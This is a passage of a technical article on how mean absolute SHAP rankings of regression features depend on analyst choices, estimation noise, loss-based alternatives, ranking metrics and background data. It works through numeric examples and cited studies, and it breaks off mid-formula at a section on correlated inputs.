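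The factor depends on the shape of the feature's distribution. It is 0.87 for a feature spread evenly over an interval and 1 for a feature that is 0 or 1 equally often. For a feature that is 1 in only one row out of a hundred, and 0 otherwise, it is 0.2, so that feature ranks below a normally distributed one with the same standardized coefficient. Mean squared SHAP gives $\beta_j^2\sigma_j^2$ for every shape. Both measures depend on how much the feature varies in the explained sample, so a feature that hardly varies there gets a low score even if its coefficient is large.

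### Choices that change the order

Even with exact SHAP values and a single fixed model, the order of the features depends on several decisions by the analyst.

A ranking can depend on which rows are explained. For example, a model of river flow might be $f=2t+10s$, where $t$ is a standardized temperature and $s$ is 1 on stormy days and 0 otherwise. One day in twenty is stormy, independently of temperature, and the background covers all days. The SHAP value of $s$ is then 9.5 on a stormy day and −0.5 on any other. Over all days, temperature ranks first, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.60 against 0.95 for the storm indicator. Over stormy days only, the storm indicator ranks first, with 9.5 against 1.60. Both rankings are correct, but an engineer who cares about floods needs the one for stormy days.

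The random choice of rows can also affect the ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained boosted-tree classifiers on a breast cancer table with 435 pairs of features. The order was unstable for 162 pairs when each model had its own split into training and test rows, and for 102 pairs when 50 models shared one split. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference to which rows were explained, but a new split also changes the training rows, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

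The ranking can depend on whether SHAP explains the target or its logarithm. Suppose a prediction is the product of two independent factors. The first is 1 or 10, equally often. The second is 100 in one row out of ten and 1 in the rest. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the model is additive, and the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.5 for the first factor and 0.36 for the second. In the original units they are about 49 and 98, so the order reverses. The few very large predictions dominate the average in the original units, and the logarithm compresses them. In contrast, multiplying the target by a constant never changes the order.

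A network that predicts both a temperature and a pressure has a separate set of SHAP values for each output, and if the scores are added together, the ranking can depend on the units. Suppose feature $a$ scores 3 kelvins and 100 pascals, while feature $b$ scores 1 kelvin and 400 pascals. Adding the numbers puts $b$ first, with 401 against 103. With pressure in kilopascals, $a$ is first, with 3.1 against 1.4. Dividing each output's scores by that output's standard deviation removes the dependence on units but gives every output the same weight, which may not be what the analyst wants. The analyst can avoid both problems by ranking the features separately for each output.

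*How to treat dummy columns.* Networks usually receive a category as columns of zeros and ones, one for each level. Suppose a category has three equally common levels that add 1, 2 and 3 to the prediction. If we treat the category as a single feature, its SHAP values are −1, 0 and 1, and their mean absolute value is 0.67. The three columns' mean absolute values add up to 2.67, four times as much. A model with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 and an intercept higher by 2 makes the same prediction for every real row, but its columns' values add up to only 0.89.

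For an additive model, the remedy is to add the signed values of a category's columns within each row before taking the absolute value. In general, this sum isn't the category's own Shapley value, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls the belief that it is a common misconception. The two differ because encoding changes how many features share an interaction. Suppose a prediction rises from 0 to 1 only when a numerical input and two dummy columns have all switched from their reference values. Each of the three gets 1/3, so the category's columns get 2/3 together. If the category is a single feature, it gets 1/2, and the numerical input's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) also warns that encoding affects the values of all the variables in the model.

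One solution is to switch all the columns of a category together, as *groupShapley* (2021) does. This also reduces the number of coalitions. The Owen value, a version of Shapley's rule for players in groups, gives each category the same total as this method does, then divides that total among the category's columns.

### The noise floor

Estimation errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative usually cancel when averaged over many rows, but not if we take absolute values first. If a feature's true SHAP value is 0 in every row and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, its mean absolute SHAP is about $0.798\times0.1=0.08$. Explaining more rows brings the average closer to 0.08 rather than to 0.

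The same error hardly affects large values. A true value of 0.1 in every row becomes 0.117 on average, while a true value of 0.3 stays at 0.300. The floor therefore distorts mainly the lower part of a ranking. If the estimates are equally noisy for all features, the floor shrinks the differences there. If the noise is unequal, it can change the order. For example, an unused feature with errors of 0.1 ranks above a feature with a precisely estimated value of 0.05. This reordering can happen with KernelSHAP on a limited budget, but not with permutation sampling.

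Sampling more coalitions per row reduces the amount by which estimation error inflates a feature's importance. For mean squared SHAP, the analyst can also estimate this inflation from repeated runs and subtract it, because error with variance $s^2$ adds exactly $s^2$ to the average square. Mean absolute SHAP has no such simple correction, because its bias depends on the unknown true SHAP values.

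The absolute value's sharp corner at zero also complicates statistical inference. Whitehouse and colleagues want confidence intervals for the SHAP values of the true relationship between inputs and outcome, which a trained model only estimates. They show that substituting the trained model for the true relationship produces a bias that shrinks too slowly for ordinary intervals to be valid. Their method adds correction terms and replaces $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$, where $\beta$ rises with the sample size so that the function approaches the absolute value. The usual normal approximation still fails for a feature with no effect, so they suggest setting a minimum on the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but makes it wider than necessary.

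### Importance measured by error

Mean absolute SHAP measures how far a feature moves the predictions. It doesn't use the measured outcomes, so a feature can rank high even if the model would predict better without it. Loss-based measures instead estimate how much a feature reduces the model's error.

Permutation importance, the simplest of these, shuffles one column and records how much the error grows. SAGE, introduced by Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, applies the Shapley formula to the error itself. Its value function is

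$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $\ell$ is a loss such as squared error, and $f_S$ is the average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. In words, the value of a coalition is the reduction in error compared with always predicting the mean.

A third option keeps the Shapley formula and squared error but replaces the outcome with the model's full prediction. The shares then add up to the variance of the predictions. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defines importance this way.

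These measures can disagree even in a two-input model. Let the inputs be independent standard normal variables, and let the outcome equal $x_1$. Suppose a network has overfitted and learned $f=x_1+0.5x_2$.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Share of prediction variance | 1 | 0.25 |
| SAGE, squared error | 1 | −0.25 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 2 | 0 |

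The network uses $x_2$, as the first two measures correctly show. SAGE gives it a negative score because adding $x_2$ to either coalition raises the squared error by 0.25. Permutation importance is 0 because shuffling $x_2$, which is noise, does not increase the error. Mean absolute SHAP is misleading here for someone who wants to know what drives the outcome.

Covert and colleagues call using mean absolute SHAP as a global measure a heuristic, and they mark it as unrelated to predictive performance in their comparison of methods. They tested how well the summed importance of a set of features correlated with the performance of models retrained on that set. On their regression task, predicting demand for shared bicycles, the correlation was 0.98 for both SAGE and permutation importance. They did not include mean absolute SHAP in this test, so the results don't show how much worse it would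 have done.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions* (Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka, 2024) compared ranking methods directly for classifiers, using synthetic data with six known relevant features and 100 bootstrap samples (random samples of the rows, drawn with replacement). With enough data, the top six features by SAGE were the correct six most of the time, while the top six by mean absolute SHAP rarely were. With half as many cases of the rarer class per feature, every method almost always failed. Shapley effects, which divide up the variation in the model's output, did about as well as SAGE. Like mean absolute SHAP, they don't use the outcomes, so ignoring outcomes can't be the only reason mean absolute SHAP did poorly in this test. The comparison is limited because the SHAP results came from an earlier experiment and all the boosted-tree data came from one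 kind of simulation.

### Exact scores that misorder relevance

João Marques-Silva and his colleagues raise a more basic objection, that exact SHAP values can rank the features of a single prediction in the wrong order. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a small regression tree with two binary inputs. The tree predicts 1 whenever $x_1=1$. Otherwise, it predicts 1.5 if $x_2=1$ and −0.5 if $x_2=0$. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the average prediction is 0.75 and the exact SHAP values are as follows:

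| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Mean absolute | | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Létoffé and colleagues explain the first row, where $x_1=1$ guarantees the prediction and $x_2$ is irrelevant, yet $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 0.25. Revealing $x_1$ before $x_2$ raises the expected prediction by 0.25, and revealing it after $x_2$ lowers the expected prediction by 0.25, so its average effect is 0.

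The same failure can also occur in regressors that are smoother than this tree. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives examples with real-valued inputs, including continuous models whose output can change only at a limited rate. In these examples, the relevant input scores 0 at the explained point, while the irrelevant input gets a nonzero score.

In the tree example, the SHAP ranking still disagrees with relevance after averaging over rows. Input $x_1$ is relevant in all four rows and $x_2$ in only two, but $x_2$ has twice the mean absolute SHAP value. The ranking is reasonable as a description of what makes the predictions vary, because $x_2$ accounts for two thirds of their variance if we split the variance using Shapley's rule. Relevance instead concerns what guarantees a prediction.

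The examples prove that a feature with a SHAP value of zero can still influence a prediction. They provide little evidence of how often this happens in trained networks, because the researchers built the regression models by hand and assumed independent, evenly spread inputs. Some evidence comes from classifiers. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts instances in which irrelevant features outscore relevant ones. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with their own alternative, which gives a coalition the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement over the top five features ranged from 0.84 on a small table of iris flowers to 0 for a convolutional network that recognized handwritten digits. Because the two methods define importance differently, low agreement shows that the definitions lead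 to different results in practice, but not which one is wrong.

For a regressor, the definition of relevance also needs a tolerance, which is how far a prediction must move before the change counts. With a tolerance of zero, almost every input of a trained network would be relevant in almost every row, because almost any change moves the output slightly. The results for regression models are therefore a good reason to distrust individual SHAP values of zero, but only weak evidence against rankings of trained networks as a whole. Létoffé and colleagues come close to rejecting such rankings when they call for a reassessment of the main conclusions drawn with SHAP.

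### Comparing two rankings

Quantifying a ranking's instability requires a measure of how much two rankings differ. The *flip rate* for two features is the share of pairs of runs that rank them in opposite orders. The other common measures compare whole rankings.

*Kendall's tau* counts the pairs of features that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for random ones. *Top-k Jaccard* compares only the first $k$ features in each ranking. It divides the number of features in both top groups by the number in at least one.

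*Rank-biased overlap* compares the two lists at every depth and gives the top the most weight. Let $A_\ell$ be the fraction of features shared by the first $\ell$ places of both lists. In the version that Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, the overlap for $n$ features is

$$(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^{\,n}A_n,\qquad p=1-\tfrac1n.$$

Suppose the first ranking is A B C D E, and a second run swaps one neighbouring pair.

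| Second ranking | Kendall's tau | Top-3 Jaccard | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B A C D E | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A B D C E | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.96 |

Kendall's tau falls by the same amount for both swaps. Top-3 Jaccard doesn't change when the top-ranked input changes, but it drops by half when C and D swap across the top-3 boundary. Rank-biased overlap penalizes the change at the top more than the swap of C and D. A paper that reports only one of these measures can therefore make the same instability look mild or severe.

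The interpretation of a top-3 Jaccard value also depends on the number of features. Two random rankings of five features have an average top-3 Jaccard of 0.46, so 0.5 is barely better than chance. With thirty features the random average is only 0.06, so 0.5 would be substantial agreement. Hwang and colleagues account for this by simulating rankings that randomly perturb a shared order and using the simulated distances as a reference.

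Researchers explained single predictions of credit-risk and other classifiers several times, using a different background sample each time. On their largest credit dataset, the ordinary distance between two sets of SHAP values almost never exceeded its reference level. The top-3 Jaccard distance exceeded its reference level in 10 to 65 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and how they sampled the background. They suggest that the features' SHAP values were so close together that small changes reordered them. Averaging over many rows should make a global ranking more stable than the ranking for a single prediction, but it helps less if all the rows share the same background sample, because their errors then tend to go in the same direction.

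### Small gaps and noisy scores

How often noise reverses two features depends on the gap between their scores relative to the variation of that gap from run to run. Suppose the true mean absolute SHAP of feature A exceeds that of feature B by 0.02, and the difference measured in a single run varies normally around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The variation could come from the estimator, the background sample, the explained rows or retraining. A run puts B first when the measured difference is below zero, half a standard deviation under its mean. The probability is

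$$q=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.02}{0.04}\right)=\Phi(-0.5)\approx0.31,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Two independent runs disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability $2q(1-q)\approx0.43$.

| Gap divided by standard deviation | One run errs | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no true order) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
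| 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% |

Caraker and colleagues call the chance that one run gets the order of two features wrong the flip rate. When there is a true order, this is lower than the rate at which two runs disagree. They checked the normal formula on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets, mainly with boosted trees. For gaps of 0.5 to 1 standard deviations, the formula predicted errors in 22.7 percent of runs, and they observed 22.9 percent. For smaller gaps, it predicted 40 percent and they observed 18 percent. Ties may explain part of the difference, since two features that the trees hardly use can both score zero. Neural networks rarely produce exact ties, so the 18 percent figure may not apply to them.

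This calculation uses the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, which separate error bars for the features don't determine. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the two vary independently, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.042, and the chance that one run errs is 32 percent. These figures rise to 0.058 and 37 percent if the scores have a correlation of −0.9, and fall to 0.013 and 7 percent if the correlation is 0.9. Recording the difference in every run makes it possible to measure this standard deviation.

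Averaging the scores from several independent runs divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs. In the original example, 16 runs reduce it from 0.04 to 0.01, and the chance of the wrong order falls from 31 percent to 2.3 percent. Averaging reduces only errors that vary between runs. The noise floor raises the scores in every run, so averaging the final scores does not remove it.

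## How background data changes the ranking

SHAP values are measured relative to a background dataset, so changing the background can change the ranking even if the model and the explained rows stay the same. If the analyst chooses a different population, such as last winter's measurements instead of the whole year's, the ranking reflects a comparison with a different baseline. The ranking can also vary because of sampling error when the software draws different random rows from the same population.

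*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) shows both effects by explaining the point (1, 2, 3, 4) for a model that adds up its four inputs. When the background is a single row of zeros, the SHAP values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the fourth input ranks first. When the background is 100 random rows with values between 0 and 10, the SHAP values are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93, so the first input has the largest magnitude. The order reverses because the rows are drawn from a population with a mean of 5, and 1 is further from 5 than 4 is. The exact values for that population are −4, −3, −2 and −1, so the differences of up to 0.34 come from the random draw.

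### Choosing the population

A ranking by mean absolute SHAP can reverse in the same way. Suppose the regressor is $f=3a+2b$, and $a$ and $b$ both follow a standard normal distribution in the explained sample. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its background mean, and *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) starts from the same product.

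If the background is centred on zero, the scores are $3\times0.798=2.39$ for $a$ and $2\times0.798=1.60$ for $b$. If only the background mean of $b$ changes to 2, the SHAP values of $b$ become $2(b-2)$. A standard normal variable lies 2.017 away from 2 on average, so $b$ now scores 4.03.

| Background mean of $b$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.39 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 2.33 |
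| 2 | 2.39 | 4.03 |

The order reverses once the background mean of $b$ is slightly more than one standard deviation from the mean of the explained rows. It is easy to create a gap that large by accident, for instance by training on data from many factories and explaining predictions for one of them.

Both rankings are correct. When the background is centred on zero, the scores show which feature makes the predictions for these rows differ. When the background mean of $b$ is 2, the SHAP values of $b$ average −4, so nearly all of its score of 4.03 is a constant offset. The scores then mostly show how these rows differ from the background.

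An analyst who only cares about differences among the explained rows can rank features by the standard deviation of their SHAP values. In this example, the standard deviations are 3 and 2 for every background. The background doesn't affect the standard deviations in any additive model, because it only shifts each feature's SHAP values by a constant. When features interact, the standard deviations can depend on the background. For $f=ab$ and a single reference row $(z_a,z_b)$, the SHAP value of $a$ is $(a-z_a)(b+z_b)/2$, so $z_b$ affects how much the SHAP value of $a$ changes with $a$.

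Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a small neural network on simulated maps of yearly temperature with 10,512 pixels each. The network had to predict the global mean temperature averaged over 80 simulations of the same year, which requires separating the warming signal from the random weather of a single simulation. They then used DeepSHAP to explain the network's prediction of 15.4°C for one map of the year 2022 against four different references.

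| Reference map | Its prediction | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| Year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

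The Himalayas are among the most important regions for explaining why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but not for explaining why the planet is warmer than 0°C. If a scientist used the zero map as the background, the tropics and subtropics would dominate the attributions. Those attributions would be correct, but few climate scientists would want to make that comparison, and the zero map is unlike any map in the training data.

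The choice of reference can also help show whether a network relies on an irrelevant pattern. The 2025 map contains a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the tropical Pacific, a natural fluctuation that should not affect the network's prediction. DeepSHAP attributed little of the difference between the two years to this region, which suggests that the network had learned not to rely on the pattern. Mamalakis and colleagues explained only one prediction in detail, so their maps are not global rankings. But if an analyst explains many rows against the same reference and averages the results, the reference affects the average too.

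### What each reference makes the ranking mean

The most common proposal is to use the whole training set, or a random sample of it, as the background. The ranking then reflects how much each input moves predictions away from the model's average prediction. This suits an analyst who wants to know which inputs make the output vary, as long as the explained rows come from the same population as the training set. Using the whole set also avoids the randomness of sampling, but a training set of 16,512 rows, like the one Geada and colleagues used for house prices, needs 165 times as many model runs as a background of 100 rows.

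Replacing the training set with its average row saves nearly all of that computation but changes the baseline that predictions are compared with. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, gives the example of $f=(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, where the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction for the average row, $(0,0)$, is 1. SHAP values computed against that row therefore explain each prediction's distance from 1 instead of from 2, and more data doesn't remove the difference.

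The average row may also describe a situation that never occurs. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, warn that this is common when a system has many variables. They make a similar point about the all-zero state, which in the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection, lies outside the set of states that the system settles into. A row of zeros in the code represents the all-zero state if the inputs are in their original units, but the average row if the analyst standardized them before training, as is usual for neural networks.

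The background can also be a state with a physical meaning. For weather and climate, Higgs and colleagues suggest the normal conditions for the time of year, a reference forecast or another run from the same set of forecasts. A ranking against the normal conditions for the date shows which variables made the explained days unusual for the season. This ranking is easy to explain, but it places features higher when their values lie far from the chosen state, as happened with $b$ in the linear example, and doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to them.

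The analyst can also start from a meaningful prediction and look for background rows that produce it. Geada and colleagues did this for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that predicted house prices in California. They chose the lowest price in the training data as their reference and used a search procedure to generate background rows with roughly that predicted price. Nearly all the SHAP values were positive, because almost every characteristic of a house raises its price above the minimum. The explanations were quite different from those computed against random training rows.

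Hentschel proposes using observed rows whose predictions are close to the model's average. The method computes the gap between each training row's prediction and the average prediction, and takes a fixed number of rows with the smallest gaps. It then shifts this window up or down until the mean gap is as close to zero as possible. The background contains only real rows, and rerunning the procedure on the same model and data gives the same ones. For the regressor $(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, Hentschel computed mean absolute SHAP over a million explained rows:

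| Background | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| The average row | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One constructed row with a prediction of 2 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| 100 random rows | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| 101 observed rows with predictions near 2 | 1.71 | 0.92 |

Here $x_1$ always ranks first, but its lead over $x_2$ ranges from 10 percent to more than 130 percent. The lead is smallest with the constructed row because that row's $x_2$ is about 1.6, far above the average, which adds a large offset to the SHAP values of $x_2$.

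A weaker form of this offset affects Hentschel's own background. Typical rows have $x_1$ near 0, where the squared term is about 1, so a prediction of 2 requires an above-average $x_2$. In the selected rows, $x_2$ averages about 0.56 instead of 0. Hentschel treats this shift as information about the model that a background of random rows averages away. But it is a drawback for a ranking, because $x_2$ gains importance from how the analyst selected the rows. The selection also depends on the trained model, so two networks trained on the same data would have different backgrounds, which makes their rankings harder to compare.

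Since there are several defensible choices, someone could also pick a background that makes a particular feature look unimportant.

### Error from random draws

After choosing a population, analysts usually draw about 100 rows from it at random and use them as the background for every explained row. In a linear model, only the background means of the features affect the SHAP values. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1, its mean over 100 random rows has a standard error of 0.1. An error in this mean shifts the feature's SHAP value equally in every explained row, so averaging over more explained rows doesn't remove the shift.

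The effect on mean absolute SHAP depends on where the explained rows lie. Suppose the draw puts the background mean too high by a small amount $\delta$. The distance to the mean grows by $\delta$ for rows below it and shrinks by $\delta$ for rows above it, so the score changes by approximately

$$\Delta I_j\approx|\beta_j|\,\delta\,\bigl[P(x_j<\bar z_j)-P(x_j>\bar z_j)\bigr].$$

If half the explained rows lie on each side, the changes cancel almost completely. For a standard normal feature centred on the background mean, an error of 0.1 changes the score by half a percent. If the feature is skewed, or the explained rows come from a different population, most rows may lie on one side and the error remains.

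Suppose the regressor is $3a+2b$ and the background population has a mean of 0 for $a$ and 1.1 for $b$. The exact scores are 2.39 for $a$ and 2.47 for $b$, so $b$ should rank first. But because 86 percent of the explained rows lie below the background mean of $b$, its score is sensitive to which background rows are drawn. With 100 background rows, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.15 between draws, and $a$ ranks first in roughly three draws in ten, however many rows the analyst explains. With 1,000 background rows, $a$ ranks first in only about one draw in 25.

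Drawing a new background sample for each explained row would make the errors vary from row to row and partly cancel in the average, but it would also raise the noise floor slightly. In a neural network with interactions, sharing one sample across rows can also change how strongly a feature's SHAP values depend on the feature's value, which makes the cancellation for centred features less reliable.

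### How much rankings vary between draws

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of this effect in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. They trained a neural network on hospital data to predict deaths among intensive-care patients from 21 variables, such as age, heart rate and blood pressure. They drew 100 random background datasets at each size tested, from 100 to 1,000 rows. With each background, they used DeepSHAP to explain the predictions for the same 13,476 admissions, then ranked the variables by the sum of their absolute SHAP values, which gives the same order as the mean.

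This design isolates the effect of the background data well because DeepSHAP has no other source of randomness. There are also so many explained rows that only an error shared across them could plausibly make the rankings differ.

Yuan and colleagues compared the exact order of two rankings with a score adapted from BLEU, a measure of translation quality. They divided each ranking into quarters and computed the fraction of neighbouring pairs within each quarter that also occurred in the other ranking. The score is the average of the fourth roots of these fractions, so a score of 1 means every pair matched. They also used the Jaccard index to measure how far the two rankings agreed on which variables belong in each quarter.

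| Background rows | Exact order | Second quarter only | Bottom quarter only | Membership of quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.432 | 0.269 | 0.619 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 0.557 | 0.387 | 0.739 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 0.644 | 0.476 | 0.818 | 0.924 |

The fourth root inflates the exact-order scores. With 21 variables, a quarter has at most five neighbouring pairs, so a single match gives a score of at least 0.67. Since the average is 0.432, more than a third of the quarters had no matching pair. The high membership scores show that variables mostly swapped places with near neighbours.

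The order was least stable in the middle of the ranking, especially in the second quarter, and most stable at the bottom. The scores in the middle are probably closer together. The variance of the SHAP values fell by a factor of 5 to 23 when the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, roughly in line with the tenfold drop expected from random sampling. Yuan and colleagues recommend the largest background the computing budget allows. Their evidence is limited to one dataset and one network, which is a classifier.

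Ihalapathirana, Chandra and colleagues (2024) also used mean absolute SHAP in *Influence of Data Characteristics on Machine Learning Classification Performance*, for three classifiers of diabetes patients with five features. The most important feature stayed first as they added data, while the others changed order. However, they used the same rows for training and as the background, so the changes in order could just as well come from changes in the models as from the background.

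### Separating the draw from the model

Hwang and colleagues compared these two sources of disagreement by using one random seed to control model training and another to select the background rows. They changed the background seed with the model fixed to see how much the explanations depend on the draw, then changed the training seed with the background fixed to see how much they depend on the model. They used five seeds, which gives ten pairs of runs for every explained row. The four main datasets are all classification problems. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, while the background draw changed them more on the two large ones, which have about 36,000 training rows each.

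The following results are for FT-Transformer, a neural network, explained by KernelSHAP with 100 random background rows. The third column gives the share of comparisons in which the top three features differed by more than the reference level that Hwang and colleagues obtained from simulated rankings.

| Dataset | Features | Top three differed | Leading feature differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
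| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the two smallest datasets, the rankings differed mostly in second and third place. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers who fall behind on payments, the top feature differed across the five runs for 68 percent of borrowers. A lender who told each borrower the main reason for a prediction would often give a different reason after a rerun.

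Hwang and colleagues could not fully control KernelSHAP's random sampling of coalitions. The sampling should matter little for the three datasets with ten features or fewer, since their budget was large enough to cover every coalition. But German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, and they evaluated at most 1,024 of them.

Their results with larger backgrounds fit this explanation. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows as the background reduced the disagreement to almost zero. On German Credit, using all 790 training rows still left 9 to 13 percent of comparisons above the reference level for the neural networks. Every run used the same rows, so the background draw can't explain this remainder. On Give Me Some Credit, the figure for the top three fell from 49 percent with 100 background rows to 19 percent with 1,600, though not always steadily at intermediate sizes.

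Explaining the 9,000 test rows of Give Me Some Credit with 100 background rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. At the same speed, 1,600 background rows would take 16 days.

Rankings can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk, yet the applicant's credit history ranked from third to eleventh across five runs. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the runs. This applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

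These figures describe rankings for single predictions by classifiers. They don't apply directly to mean absolute SHAP, because part of the error cancels when some explained rows lie above the background mean and others below it. The hospital study is closer to the usual global ranking, and it shows that the error may not cancel completely.

### K-means and other summaries

A common way to avoid a random draw is to summarize the training data with k-means, which divides the rows into $k$ clusters and represents each by its centre. These centres serve as the background. Because every training row contributes to a centre, repeated runs produce nearly the same background.

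Hwang and colleagues confirmed that k-means greatly reduced the variation between runs, then compared the explanations with those from the full training set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the reference level in 89 percent of comparisons with k-means and 6 percent with random rows. Across all the models, the k-means figure ranged from 78 to 90 percent. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because some of the neural-network runs also differed slightly in the predictions they explained.

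A cluster centre is an average row, so in a nonlinear model it has the same weakness as the average of the whole dataset. Take $f=x^2$, where $x$ is a standard normal variable. The average prediction over the data is 1. K-means with two clusters puts the centres at about −0.80 and 0.80, where the model predicts 0.64. Every SHAP value is therefore too high by 0.36 in every rerun. More clusters reduce the error, but when there are many features, it is hard to cover the data closely with 100 centres.

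In a linear model, by contrast, k-means causes no such error if each centre is weighted by the size of its cluster, because the weighted centres have the same mean as the data. The software does not always apply these weights. In the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, KernelSHAP used them, but the permutation estimator weighted all centres equally, so a cluster of ten unusual rows counted as much as a cluster of a thousand ordinary ones.

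Geada and colleagues viewed k-means more favourably. In their house-price example, the SHAP values from 100 cluster centres were very similar to those from all 16,512 training rows. They compared the values on a chart and did not measure changes of rank. Their result is compatible with that of Hwang and colleagues, who also found that the k-means values were close to the full-data values by ordinary distance, even though the order of the top features changed.

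*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) proposes selecting a set of real rows that resembles the full distribution more closely than a random sample of the same size. It reports more accurate explanations with less variation. When Hwang and colleagues tested this method on Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of comparisons with different leading features from 42.9 to 32.0 percent. On German Credit and Diabetes, it was no better than random rows.

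### What is known for regressors

The effect of choosing another background population is easy to demonstrate for regressors, as with the climate network and the house-price model. There is less evidence about the effect of different random draws from the same population. Hentschel drew 1,000 random backgrounds of 101 rows each for the regressor $(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, keeping the explained rows fixed. Across these draws, the standard deviation of each feature's average signed SHAP value was about 13 percent of its mean absolute SHAP value.

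The ranking is steadier than this figure suggests, because it uses absolute values. The distribution of $x_2$ is symmetric, and by the formula for small errors its score varies by less than 1 percent. The squared term in $x_1$ has a skewed distribution, with about 65 percent of rows below its mean, and the score of $x_1$ varies by about 4 percent. With random backgrounds, $x_1$ scores more than twice as high as $x_2$, so redrawing the backgrounds would almost never change their order. It could change the order of two features whose scores differed by only a few percent.

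*Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (He, Li and Gong, 2026) also found stable rankings, using real measurements. The study predicted the strength of a low-carbon alternative to cement from 3,053 published test results. The rankings by mean absolute SHAP were almost identical for backgrounds of 50 to 200 rows. However, the study averaged the scores over ten different splits into training and test data. If the draws are independent, averaging ten backgrounds of 50 rows reduces the random error about as much as using a single background of 500. The result supports averaging over repeated runs, but it doesn't show that one draw of 50 rows would have given the same ranking.

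## Correlated inputs in a fixed model

Even if the network, the explained rows and the background population stay the same, the ranking can change when the analyst switches from marginal SHAP to *conditional SHAP*, which fills in absent features with values that are probable given the known ones. Its value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

the average prediction over all rows that share the explained row's values for the features in $S$. In a table of Madrid weather where the only known feature is a temperature of 35°C, conditional SHAP fills in a summer month, while marginal SHAP may fill in January.

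The two rules generally give different SHAP values unless the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, says that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based explanation.

### An unused input that outranks a used one

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the readings of two thermometers in the same room, and $c$ is an unrelated quantity such as the load on a machine. All three are standard normal, $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $c$ is independent of both. The regressor is

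$$f=a+0.4c,$$

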